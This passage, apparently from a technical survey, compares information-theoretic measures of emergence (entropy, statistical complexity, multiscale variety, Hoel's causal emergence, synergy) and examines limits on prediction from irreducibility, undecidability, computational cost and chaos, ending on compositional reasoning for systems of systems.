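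They also define complexity as 4 × emergence × self-organisation, which is zero for both the scattered and the gathered agents and highest halfway between. They tested the measures on 1,000 random networks of 100 nodes, each of which was on or off. A random table set each node's next state from the states of *K* nodes on average. Emergence was low with few connections, because most nodes settled down, and high with many, because the nodes kept changing erratically. Complexity peaked when *K* was between 2 and 3. Since *K* is part of the design, a designer could forecast roughly how erratic such a network will be, though not which nodes will be on.

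The scores also depend on the scale of observation. In the string 10101010, emergence is 1 for single digits because half of them are ones. It is 0 for pairs of digits because the string is just "10" repeated. Entropy can also rise at one scale while it falls at another. Suppose four of the eight agents are in one cell on the left and four in one cell on the right, and all eight then spread evenly over the four left-hand cells. The entropy of the cells rises from 1 bit to 2, while the entropy of the halves falls from 1 bit to 0. Gershenson and Heylighen make the same general point in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, where they argue that one system can appear to organise or disorganise itself, depending on the level of description. Gershenson's later review, *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024), treats self-organisation as a way of describing systems, not a property they have.

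None of these numbers measures whether anyone could have predicted the gathering. If the agents are equally likely to meet in any cell on each run, a forecaster who has to name one agent's final cell beforehand still faces 3 bits of uncertainty. Once they have gathered, however, seeing one agent reveals where the other seven are.

### Order paid for with disorder

By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. H. Van Dyke Parunak and Sven Brueckner, who work on software agents, argued in 2001 that agents at the macro level can still become more orderly if they interact with a micro level whose entropy rises. In their example, one agent releases particles of an artificial scent, which wander off at random, and a second agent follows the scent towards its source. The particles' entropy rises as they spread, while the second agent's movements become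 less random.

If the eight agents found their meeting place in this way, the 3-bit fall in the entropy of their positions would come with a much larger rise in the entropy of the scent. This would also explain why an ant colony can look more orderly to an observer who counts ants than to one who counts scent particles.

The proposal describes one way to coordinate agents, but it does not let a designer calculate how much order will appear. Particles that no agent can smell become just as disordered but organise nothing. A simulation also does not have to contain the matching disorder. A program can send all eight agents to cell 1 without anything in the simulated world becoming more random. The second law is still satisfied because the computer that runs the program gives off heat.

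### How much of the stored information is useful

A cup of rice thrown on the floor has high entropy, and a full list of the grains' positions would be very long. But as Prokopenko, Boschetti and Ryan note in *An Information-Theoretic Primer on Complexity, Self-Organisation and Emergence*, the pattern can be described statistically by saying only that the grains lie at random. Shalizi and the physicist James Crutchfield built this distinction between full and statistical descriptions into a measure of prediction.

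They sort the possible histories of a system into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. The entropy of the causal states, called statistical complexity (*C*), is the amount of information about the past that a forecaster has to keep. The mutual information between past and future (*E*) is how much that information reduces uncertainty about the future. The efficiency of prediction is

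*e* = *E* ÷ *C*.

For example, a pump might be on half the time and have a 90 percent chance of staying in the same state from one minute to the next. A forecaster has to remember whether it is on, which takes 1 bit. This reduces the uncertainty about the next minute from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The efficiency is that reduction, 0.53 bits, divided by the 1 bit remembered, or 0.53. If the pump switched reliably every minute, the efficiency would be 1.

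In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore use this ratio to make Shalizi's definition of emergence exact, by requiring the macro variables to have a higher *e* than the micro variables they summarise. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon with fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, so only its internal energy varies at the macro level. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, and each millisecond adds 4.4 bits of new uncertainty. That leaves 28.9 useful bits, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying every atom takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which about half are still useful a nanosecond later, an efficiency of 0.5. The macro description has the higher efficiency, so it emerges from the micro one under this definition.

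The two time steps differ by a factor of a million, which works against the macro description. Its efficiency would be almost 1 over a nanosecond, and the efficiency of the micro description would be almost 0 over a millisecond. Coarse-graining doesn't always help, and Crutchfield calls it "submergence" when the coarser variables are less efficient to predict.

A variable can have high efficiency without giving a detailed forecast. The argon's internal energy is easy to predict partly because it leaves out almost everything about the atoms, so its efficiency of 0.87 doesn't help predict what any one atom will do.

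### Three bits with an even sum

Efficiency compares two descriptions of the same whole. *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety* (Bar-Yam, 2004) instead examines what observers miss if they look at only some of the parts.

Suppose three switches can each be on (1) or off (0), and the number that are on must be even. Bar-Yam requires an odd number, but the arithmetic is the same. Of the eight possible settings, the rule allows only 000, 011, 101 and 110. If these are equally likely, each switch is on half the time, and any two switches show 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. The mutual information between any two switches is therefore 0 bits. An engineer who tested every pair would find no connection, even though the first two switches together determine the third.

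Bar-Yam's multiscale variety sorts the system's information by how many parts share it:

- **Held by one switch alone:** 0 bits, because the other two switches always reveal its setting.
- **Shared by exactly two switches:** 3 bits. Once an observer knows one switch, each of the other two reveals the other, which gives 1 bit for each of the three pairs.
- **Shared by all three switches:** −1 bit. This corrects the total, since the whole has only four equally likely settings, or 2 bits.

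The variety at a given scale is the information shared by at least that many parts. It is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 bits at scale 1, 3 − 1 = 2 bits at scale 2 and −1 bit at scale 3. Bar-Yam takes a negative value like this to indicate a constraint that applies to the whole but to none of its subsets. With ten switches, the values alternate between positive and negative and reach 126 bits in magnitude, although the whole system holds only 9 bits.

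Bar-Yam calls this strong emergence, but anyone who reads the design can learn the rule. It is hidden only from someone who watches fewer than all of the switches. Similarly, when departments share a fixed total budget, one can raise its spending only if another cuts, but its own accounts may not show that limit.

Intervening in a system can reveal things that observing it does not. If the rule is enforced, an engineer can't flip one of the three switches alone but can flip two at once. This is a reason to test how the constituents of a system of systems respond to changes, as well as recording what they normally do. Integration tests that connect only two systems at a time may also miss a rule that involves three.

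### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel builds such interventions into the measure itself. Together with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, he introduced a theory of "causal emergence" in 2013. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines effective information as the mutual information between what an experimenter does to a system and what happens next. The experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records the following state. Then

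effective information = *H*(next state) − average *H*(next state, given the state that was set).

The first term is high when the interventions lead to many different results. The second is the noise that remains once the experimenter knows which state was set. A light switch that always works has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 settings that each give a different brightness has 8 bits.

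An example is a system with four states, A, B, C and D. If it is in A, B or C, its next state is A, B or C, with a probability of one third each. If it is in D, it stays there.

1. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits.
2. After A, B or C, the next state has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After D it has none. The average is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits.
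3. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C into one macro state, M, gives a system that stays in whichever state it is set to, M or D. If each is set half the time, the next state has 1 bit of entropy and there is no noise, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than in the micro description, a gain Hoel calls causal emergence. If more states join the random mixing, the micro value shrinks towards zero, while the macro value remains 1 bit.

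Hoel also gives an example without noise, a network of six logic gates, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs are on. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 states lead to the same next state, so knowing the intervention gives less information about the next state than it could. Grouping the gates into larger elements raises the effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

Hoel compares the macro description to an error-correcting code. An engineer with a noisy telephone line can communicate reliably by using only signals that the receiver will not confuse. Similarly, someone controlling the four-state system has no reason to distinguish A from B, because the choice makes no difference to what follows.

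A whole that shows causal emergence can still be predicted from its parts. Calculating the micro value requires the full table of transitions, and the macro behaviour follows from that table. Hoel accepts this and separates prediction from causation. In his example, the positions and speeds of all the particles in a room would be enough to predict what its thermostat reads. A reading of 20°C requires the room to be at that temperature, but it doesn't require any one exact arrangement of particles.

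The measures also give different results for this chain. Shalizi and Moore would put A, B and C into one causal state from the start, because all three give the same probabilities for the future. If runs start equally often in each state, both *E* and *C* are 0.81 bits before and after grouping. The efficiency is 1 at both levels, so there is no emergence by their definition.

### Where the extra 0.19 bits come from

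The gain depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. At the micro level, Hoel gives A, B, C and D equal weight, so the group M has a weight of three quarters. At the macro level, he gives M and D equal weight, which reduces M's weight to a half. The two values therefore come from different experiments. The table shows what happens if the weights stay the same when the states are grouped.

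| How often the experimenter sets each state | Micro level | After grouping A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D a quarter each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A, B and C a sixth each, D half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Grouping doesn't change the value in either row. Hoel's gain comes from comparing the micro value in the top row with the macro value in the bottom row. In general, grouping states can preserve or reduce mutual information but never increase it, so the macro description can have a higher value only if the weights change too.

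Hoel defends equal weights by comparing them to a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance so that the result reflects the treatment and not people's habits. Some such choice is necessary, because if a light switch has never moved, records of normal operation can't show that it controls the light. But a trial with four equal groups measures something different from a trial with two, and the system doesn't determine which is right. If D occurred only once in a thousand times in practice, learning whether the system was in M or D would give its operator about 0.01 bits of information.

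Hoel's original method looks for the grouping with the most effective information. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that this search ignores errors that the grouping may introduce, and that critics have objected to the resulting distortion. For example, if a planner groups Granovetter's crowds by their average threshold, setting the average to 49.5 could produce either a full riot or a single rioter, depending on how the individual thresholds are set. Such a grouping fails Carroll and Parola's test. Later versions of the method therefore also require macro states to predict micro states to a set accuracy.

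*Software in the natural world* (2024) goes further and looks for macro processes that are closed, meaning that micro details don't improve a prediction based on the process's own past. Similarly, a programmer can follow a program without tracking the electrons in the chip. The four-state chain meets this condition, since knowing whether the system is in A or B doesn't help predict whether it will be in M.

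### Hoel's 2025 revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that some researchers have criticised the uniform distribution of interventions. He also faults his first theory for picking out a single best scale, since a computer, for example, works at the levels of circuits, machine code and applications at once.

The new theory starts from sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't occur without it. Hoel generalises these to determinism, which is high when there is little noise, and specificity, which is high when different causes have different effects. For a system with *n* states,

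determinism = 1 − (average noise ÷ log₂ *n*),

specificity = *H*(next state) ÷ log₂ *n*,

and the score of a scale is determinism + specificity − 1. Hoel then follows a path from the micro level upwards, merging states step by step, and credits each scale with whatever it adds to the score. He discards groupings whose behaviour doesn't match that of the states beneath them.

The four-state chain shows how this works:

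| Scale | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | |
| A and B merged, C, D | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C merged, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The first theory would have identified only the last scale. The revision also attributes some of the gain to the middle scale, and Hoel calls a system more complex if its gains are spread over many scales.

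Hoel presents the new foundation as robust across background assumptions, but he still calculates with equal weights at each scale. In this example the gain survives a change of weights. If M keeps its weight of three quarters, the grouped chain scores 0.81 and the four-state chain scores 0.41. But the gain comes entirely from dividing by log₂ *n*, because the mutual information is 0.81 bits at both levels and the formula divides it by 2 for four states and by 1 for two. The revised measure therefore depends on how much it rewards a description for having fewer states, instead of on the weights. Rewarding fewer states may be reasonable, but it is also a choice.

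### Synergy

Fernando Rosas and colleagues (2020) used a different approach that does not require searching through possible groupings. It starts from partial information decomposition, which divides the information several sources give about a target into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one source, redundant information is available from any of several sources, and synergistic information is available only from the sources together. In the even-sum example, one switch alone gives no information about the third, but two together determine it, so the whole 1 bit is synergistic.

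For Rosas and colleagues, a system is causally emergent if its parts have synergistic information about its future. Measuring synergy exactly is difficult in large systems, so they also gave a simpler test. An analyst chooses a macro variable *V*, such as whether the number of switches that are on is even or odd, and calculates

Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* later) − the sum of *I*(each part now; *V* later).

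If Ψ is above zero, the macro variable predicts its own future better than the parts do when an analyst examines them one at a time and adds up the results.

Suppose three switches change at random every minute, except that the number switched on stays even if it starts even and odd if it starts odd. If half the runs start even and half odd, the present number gives 1 bit of information about the later number, and each switch alone gives 0 bits. Ψ is therefore 1, so the system is emergent.

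The four-state chain also passes if its states are the settings of two switches and D is the state in which both are on. Let *V* record whether the system is in D, and suppose runs start equally often in each state. *V* then gives 0.81 bits of information about its own future, and each switch gives 0.31 bits about *V*'s future, so Ψ is 0.81 − (2 × 0.31) = 0.19.

The eight gathered agents give a very different result. Suppose they stay together in a cell that varies between runs, and *V* is the group's location. *V* gives 3 bits about its own future, but so does each agent, so the test subtracts the same 3 bits eight times and Ψ is 3 − 24 = −21. The negative result is harmless here, since any single agent's location is enough to predict the group's and no synergy is needed. But in a system with both redundancy and synergy, the repeated subtraction could hide real emergence. As *Emergence and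 Causality in Complex Systems* points out, the test is only a sufficient condition, so a negative result does not rule out emergence. The analyst also has to choose the macro variable beforehand, and a poor choice can miss emergence that another variable would reveal.

This measure uses the frequencies in the data, so it doesn't require choosing interventions as Hoel's does, but those frequencies only describe how the system has behaved so far. An association in the data may also come from an outside influence on all the parts, such as weather that slows every car on a road. However, the measure needs only ordinary recordings, so it can be used where nobody can reset the system at will. Researchers have since measured synergy in groups of language models.

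### What a designer can calculate

For someone who has a design but no running system, the measures differ greatly in what they require.

| Measure | What counts as emergence | Can a designer calculate it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Mnif and Müller-Schloer | A fall in entropy | Only by simulating the design; otherwise it needs records from the start and end of a run |
| Gershenson and Fernández | High entropy in the output | Only by simulating the design; otherwise it needs a record of the output |
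| Shalizi and Moore | More efficient prediction at the macro level | Yes for simple models such as a gas; otherwise it needs long records |
| Bar-Yam | A constraint on the whole that no subset shows | Yes, from the permitted states and their probabilities |
| Hoel, both versions | Stronger causal relations at the macro level | Yes, from a complete table of transitions |
| Rosas and colleagues | A macro variable that predicts more than the separate parts | Yes if a model gives all the probabilities; in practice it usually needs recordings |

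Hoel's measures come closest to a calculation from component design, since the wiring diagram of a few logic gates supplies the whole table. In the post *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, he writes that he and Abel Jansma have found ways to build causal emergence into a system. Size is the main obstacle. Thirty components that can each be on or off have about a billion joint states, so the table has about a billion billion entries, one for every pair of states. The number of possible groupings grows even faster, from 15 for four states to 4,140 for eight.

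Some researchers therefore train neural networks to find a good grouping from data. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes one such method, NIS+, which searches for macro variables with high effective information and has found them in simulated data and brain recordings. Researchers are still working on better estimates for large systems, as the title of *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) indicates.

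These measures are even harder to apply to a system of systems, because the owners may not disclose how their constituent systems respond, and people make many of the decisions. Nobody could set a working air defence network to each of its possible states to see what happens. Engineers can simulate the design and apply any of the measures to the results, but the simulation includes only the interactions they thought of. Once the simulation is good enough, they can also observe the whole system's behaviour in it directly.

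The measures can still be useful as targets. Prokopenko and colleagues describe work on a simulated snake-like robot with no central controller, only separate actuators along its body. The designers scored possible control rules by estimating how much the actuators' past movements revealed about their future ones, and evolved rules that made the robot move sideways like a rattlesnake. The information shared between groups of actuators grew as the robot began to move, fell when an obstacle disrupted the pattern, and recovered once the robot was past it. A monitor could use such a drop to detect that coordination had failed, even if nobody had predicted the obstacle.

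Information measures might also give some advance warning. In *What is emergence, after all?* (2026), Rizi notes that mutual information rises near critical points, where a small change in conditions can transform the whole, such as the temperature of about 450°C at which a fridge magnet loses its magnetism. If operators saw the mutual information between constituent systems rising, they would know that the systems were becoming more dependent on one another, but not what the systems were about to do. They would also have to measure more than pairs, since in Bar-Yam's example the mutual information between any two switches is zero even though two switches together determine the third.

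## Mathematical limits on deriving the whole from the parts

A forecaster who knows every part of a system, every rule by which the parts interact and the exact starting state might still be unable to predict what the whole will do. Broad's archangel could, because it can do any calculation. But predicting some systems takes so much calculation that nobody could finish it in time to be useful. For other systems, researchers have proved that no single method gives the right answer in every case. Hardly anyone disputes those proofs, but people disagree about how much they matter for systems that engineers build.

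### One row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight different colourings, and a rule gives the new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. This is rule 110, whose bottom row is 110 in binary:

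| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some rules have obvious shortcuts. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so a run of *w* black cells loses one cell from each end at every step and has *w* − 2*t* left after *t* steps. Rule 90 also has a shortcut, although from a random start its pattern looks random throughout. It makes a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the first row. The same holds for any power of two, so a random appearance is poor evidence that a process has no shortcut.

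Wolfram sorted cellular automaton rules into those that settle down, those that repeat, those that look random, and those that produce moving structures that collide and interact. He conjectured that most rules in the last two groups are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no real shortcut to finding out what they do other than running them step by step. Bedau equated this property with weak emergence.

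Proof has been harder to find. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right first row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that computing a later cell requires simulating every step in sequence. The underlying theorem is a little weaker, showing only that a fast parallel method for predicting rule 110 would yield one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but no one has proved that it doesn't.

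Even less is certain about rule 30. Wolfram offered prizes for answers to questions about the column of cells below a single black starting cell, including whether it ever repeats and how much work it takes to find a given cell. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that stays one colour, but not one that repeats a longer pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of the step number, last digit first. Such a machine would need at least 8,191 states to produce the column. That excludes some simple shortcuts, but how much work it takes to find a given cell is still unknown.

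### A computer made of trivial rules

The parts of an automaton can be far simpler than the whole. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) assigns rules 36, 37 and 5 to successive cells, repeating in that order. When every cell follows the same one of these rules, the automaton soon produces only frozen or blinking patterns. But if the block 100 stands for a white cell and 000 for a black one, three steps of the mixture exactly reproduce one step of rule 110. Since rule 110 is universal, the mixture is too.

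Rule 110 is asymmetric between left and right, although each of the three rules is symmetric. The asymmetry comes from the order of the rules. Simply alternating two symmetric rules could not produce it, because the sequence would look the same in both directions.

Anyone with the plan of the arrangement can check by hand that the mixture reproduces all eight cases of rule 110, though someone who had tested each rule alone would expect it to settle down quickly. Predicting what rule 110 itself will do is harder.

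### Undecidable questions

A forecaster can still learn the state of an irreducible process at step one million by running it, but there may be no method for answering questions about what will *ever* happen. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method does this correctly for every program.

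The proof starts by supposing that a program H can always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". H's answer is therefore wrong when D is given its own text, so H cannot exist.

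Running a program can confirm that it stops, but no finite run can confirm that it never will. Universal automata have the same problem, because asking whether a certain pattern will ever appear can be equivalent to asking whether some program stops. The question may still be easy to answer for particular programs.

### An Ising lattice that computes

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, extended the argument to the Ising lattice, a standard model of magnetic materials. It is a grid of spins, each in state 0 or 1, whose energy depends on the states of neighbouring spins and on any external magnetic field. In their version, one small block of interactions repeats forever, so a description of that block covers all the parts. They asked about the magnetisation, the proportion of spins in state 1, when the lattice is in its ground state (the arrangement with the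 lowest energy). The proof works as follows:

1. Design blocks of spins that act as logic circuits. If a field fixes the spins along one edge as the input, the lowest-energy arrangement gives the correct output along the opposite edge.
2. Join the blocks so that each row of them computes one step of a universal automaton. The ground state is then a picture of the automaton's entire history, with one direction of the grid serving as time.
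3. Use a field along the first row to set the automaton's starting state, which contains the program.
4. Add large "magnifier" blocks whose spins are all 0 or all 1, depending on the state of one automaton cell. These blocks dominate the lattice, so its magnetisation reveals the average proportion of living cells.
5. Choose an automaton in which that proportion depends on what the program does. A general method for computing the magnetisation would then answer an undecidable question about programs.

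Different magnifiers give the same result for other properties, such as how strongly distant spins are correlated. Gu and colleagues conclude that even a complete theory of the fundamental particles might not let physicists derive every large-scale law.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for all such lattices, though physicists have solved many particular ones. It also implies that for at least one lattice, nobody can prove what the magnetisation is. This is not strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because the interactions and the field determine the magnetisation, and an archangel who could inspect infinitely many spins could find it.

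### The spectral gap

In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved a similar result for quantum materials. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a system's lowest-energy state and its next lowest. A material with a gap behaves very differently at low temperatures from one without. Cubitt and colleagues considered an endless square grid of identical particles, each interacting only with its neighbours, and proved that no algorithm can always determine from a description of those interactions whether there is a gap.

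Cubitt and colleagues built interactions whose ground state contains every step of a computation at once, an idea that goes back to Richard Feynman. One of the numbers describing the interactions encodes a program in its digits, and the computation reads the digits and runs the program. If the program halts, the energy rises slightly. For a single computation, this increase shrinks towards zero as the grid grows, so they used a pattern of tiles that never repeats exactly but contains squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along an edge of each square. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds energy, and the total grows with the area of the grid. They then combined this system with a gapless one so that the extra energy raises the gapless system's states well above the ground state. The material therefore has a gap if the program halts and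 no gap if it runs forever.

The proof implies that extrapolation from small samples can fail without warning, even though every sample is finite. As the grid grows, the material looks gapless until the squares are large enough for the program to finish, and then a full-sized gap appears. The size at which this happens can be enormous, and no algorithm can compute it in general.

Cubitt and colleagues described their models as highly artificial and did not know whether small changes would destroy the effect. Researchers later extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) found in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that the chain construction is extremely fragile. It uses markers to divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. The energy each marker adds almost exactly cancels the energy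 it saves, leaving a tiny net saving that shrinks very rapidly as segments get longer. Adding any fixed amount of energy per marker, however small, outweighs that saving in long segments. The question then becomes decidable, because checking chains up to a computable length settles it. Real materials are unlikely to have such an exact cancellation. It is unknown whether the two-dimensional result is similarly fragile, though Castilla-Castellano and Lucia suggest that no comparably simple change would undo it.

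An undecidable question can also have a partial answer. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, studied the gap in the interior of an infinite system, where edges have no effect. They proved that this version is undecidable too, but found an algorithm that gives upper limits on the gap, which fall towards the true value with more computation. No algorithm can produce lower limits that rise towards it in the same way, and in general nobody can calculate how close the current upper limit is. A physicist can therefore prove that a gap is smaller than some value, but has no general way to prove that a gap exists.

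### Finite systems and the cost of an answer

These theorems apply only to systems with unlimited space or time, but engineers build finite systems. A deterministic system with finitely many states and no outside influences must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. A long enough simulation would therefore answer any question about its future.

The obstacle is then computing time. A system of 300 on-off parts has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. But running the system for a million steps from one known start takes only 300 million updates, which a laptop can do quickly. The number of states matters when a question covers every possible start, such as whether any of them leads to deadlock. Even then, one argument may cover many states at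 once, as Harris and Topaz's condition does for every shock up to a given size. Engineers use such arguments to verify real designs.

*Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) finds that computing how far correlations extend in finite Ising lattices is NP-complete. No known method stays fast for all large lattices, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Such results concern the worst cases, and particular cases can be easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is just as hard in general, and trying every route is infeasible even for 100 towns, but programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands.

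Gu and colleagues accept that finite systems are computable. They argue, however, that physicists understand real materials through ideas such as phase transitions, which are exact only in infinite systems. This is a good reason to consider infinite lattices when explaining a material, but it does not prevent anyone from predicting how a particular finite lattice will behave.

### Asking for less detail

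In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler descriptions of all 256 elementary rules, because forecasters rarely need to know the colour of every cell. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and chose a way to turn each block into one coarse cell. They then applied a strict version of Carroll and Parola's test, accepting a rule for the coarse cells only if one step of it exactly matched *N* steps of the original rule for every possible start.

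The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. It failed for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right exchanged, black and white exchanged, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether these rules have no coarse description or the search had too little computing power to find one.

Rule 146 is one of the successes. It produces seemingly random patterns, but if a coarse cell is black only when all three cells in its block are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128. A forecaster can then use the formula for rule 128 to predict that a run of 21 black coarse cells will disappear after 11 coarse steps, or 33 steps of the original rule, whatever the small-scale pattern around it does.

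In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car advances if the space ahead is empty. They grouped cells in pairs and obtained a three-colour automaton that distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A planner could use it to follow the jams without tracking individual cars.

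The total of 240 makes the method look more useful for prediction than it is. Rule 110 counts as a success partly because it never produces the pattern 01010, which can therefore appear only in the first row. If a coarse cell is black for that pattern and white for every other, all the coarse cells are white after the start, so the forecast is always right but gives almost no information about Rule 110's behaviour. Rule 110 also has coarse descriptions that keep more detail, but these were not shown to be easier to predict.

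Song and Grochow's *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) extended the exhaustive search from blocks of four cells to seven and found 56 more cases in which one elementary rule describes another. In 32 of these, the coarse description likewise only records that some pattern stops appearing. The search still found no coarse description for the 16 remaining rules, and Song and Grochow knew of no way to prove that a rule has none at any block size.

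### Does irreducibility imply unpredictability?

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that it does not. He points out that Wolfram never defined irreducibility precisely, and examines what it could mean:

- **An undecidable question.** The halting problem rules out one method for all cases, but a scientist can use different methods for different cases.
- **A process that is already the fastest way to its result.** Computer scientists compare methods by how their work grows as a problem gets larger. A method that loses this comparison can still be quicker for the sizes that matter in practice.
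- **A problem as hard as finding the shortest route.** This makes exact answers expensive, but good approximations are often cheap.

On each reading, irreducibility rules out only a prediction that covers every case, reaches indefinitely far ahead or is perfectly exact. No science meets those standards. Weather forecasters, for example, are scored by degree, not just as right or wrong. On one common score, where lower is better, a forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.48 when claiming 60 percent confidence and 0.66 when claiming 90 percent.

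Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that philosophers who base emergence on irreducibility face a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means "not perfectly predictable", every natural phenomenon is emergent and the word "emergent" is useless. If they accept ordinary standards of prediction, an irreducible process may be predictable, so irreducibility does not guarantee emergence.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument shows that irreducibility alone does not imply unpredictability. It does not show that a useful approximation exists in any given case, and some questions have no approximate version. For example, an operator who needs to know whether two trains will ever enter the same section of track needs an exact answer. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to a failure to find the right variables. That may be true of some systems, but better variables cannot provide a general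 method for answering a provably undecidable question.

### Small errors that grow

Chaos limits prediction for a different reason. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless, even if the forecaster has the right rule and unlimited computing power.

A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part and repeat. The result after *t* steps is the fractional part of 2ᵗ times the starting number, so the process is not irreducible. But the error also doubles at each step. If the forecaster knows the start to within one part in a million, the forecast is useless after about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more steps. In general, if errors grow in proportion to *e*^(*λt*), the forecast stays within a tolerance Δ until about

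*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(Δ ÷ starting error).

When Rule 110 runs on a computer, the programmer knows the first row exactly, so there is no measurement error, but the calculation may still be long.

Coarse descriptions can also stay predictable when the details are chaotic. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a short segment of the first row under rule 146, the effects spread without limit, but the coarse pattern stayed exactly the same. Similarly, air pressure stays predictable even though, according to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office room becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

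Errors can also occur while a system is running. Noronha gave every cell in his mixture a small chance of flipping at each step. Some flips create boundaries between regions that are out of step with each other, and these boundaries drift until they collide and vanish. He found that their density grows with the square root of the flip rate. If one cell in 10,000 flips per step, his formula gives about one boundary for every 40 blocks. An engineer could therefore estimate how reliable this universal computer is without being able to predict the results of its computations.

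### Which questions a designer can answer

The table assumes that the designer knows all the parts, rules and connections.

| Question about the design | Can the designer answer it? |
|---|---|
| What will the state be after a set number of steps from an exactly known start? | Yes, by simulation, and sometimes by a much faster formula |
| Can this finite system ever reach a forbidden state from any start? | Yes in principle; the cost may be prohibitive unless one argument covers many states |
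| Will a system with unlimited memory or size ever do something? | Often for a particular design, but no method works for all designs |
| What will averages and other large-scale features be? | Often, if a coarse description exists; some such descriptions are trivial, and for some infinite lattices even averages are undecidable |
| What will a chaotic system do in detail? | Only for a limited time, which better measurements extend slowly |
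| Will a much larger version behave like the prototype? | Not from the prototype's behaviour alone; the designer needs an argument that covers the larger size |

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of designs, but a designer has to understand only one of them and can choose parts and connections that make the important questions easier to answer. Physicists have similarly studied the spectral gap in simpler systems. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia note that the problem has been completely solved for one simple class of chains, in which each particle has only two states and the ground state minimises the energy of every interaction at once.

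## What engineers have and have not predicted from component designs

People disagree about how much an engineer can predict from a particular design before the system runs. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, attributes unwanted emergence to ignorance of requirements, components or interactions. If he is right, more careful analysis could prevent many failures. The systems engineer Duane Hybertson, whose view Adcock and colleagues summarise, thinks knowing what will emerge from a design requires hindsight. For a new type of system, he considers prediction "virtually impossible" until people have built several and watched them in use.

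### Proving the whole from its parts

The best case for analysis is compositional reasoning, which means proving a property of the whole from proved properties of the parts and their interfaces. A basic tool is the assume-guarantee rule:

1. Component A guarantees property P as long as its surroundings meet assumption Q.
2. Component B guarantees Q, whatever A does.
3. Therefore A and B together guarantee P.

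Suppose a radar never sends more than ten reports a second, and a command computer answers every report within half a second if it receives no more than ten a second. An engineer who connects them knows that every report will get an answer within half a second, without testing the pair or knowing how either works inside. This is useful in a system of systems, whose owners may not want to reveal such details.

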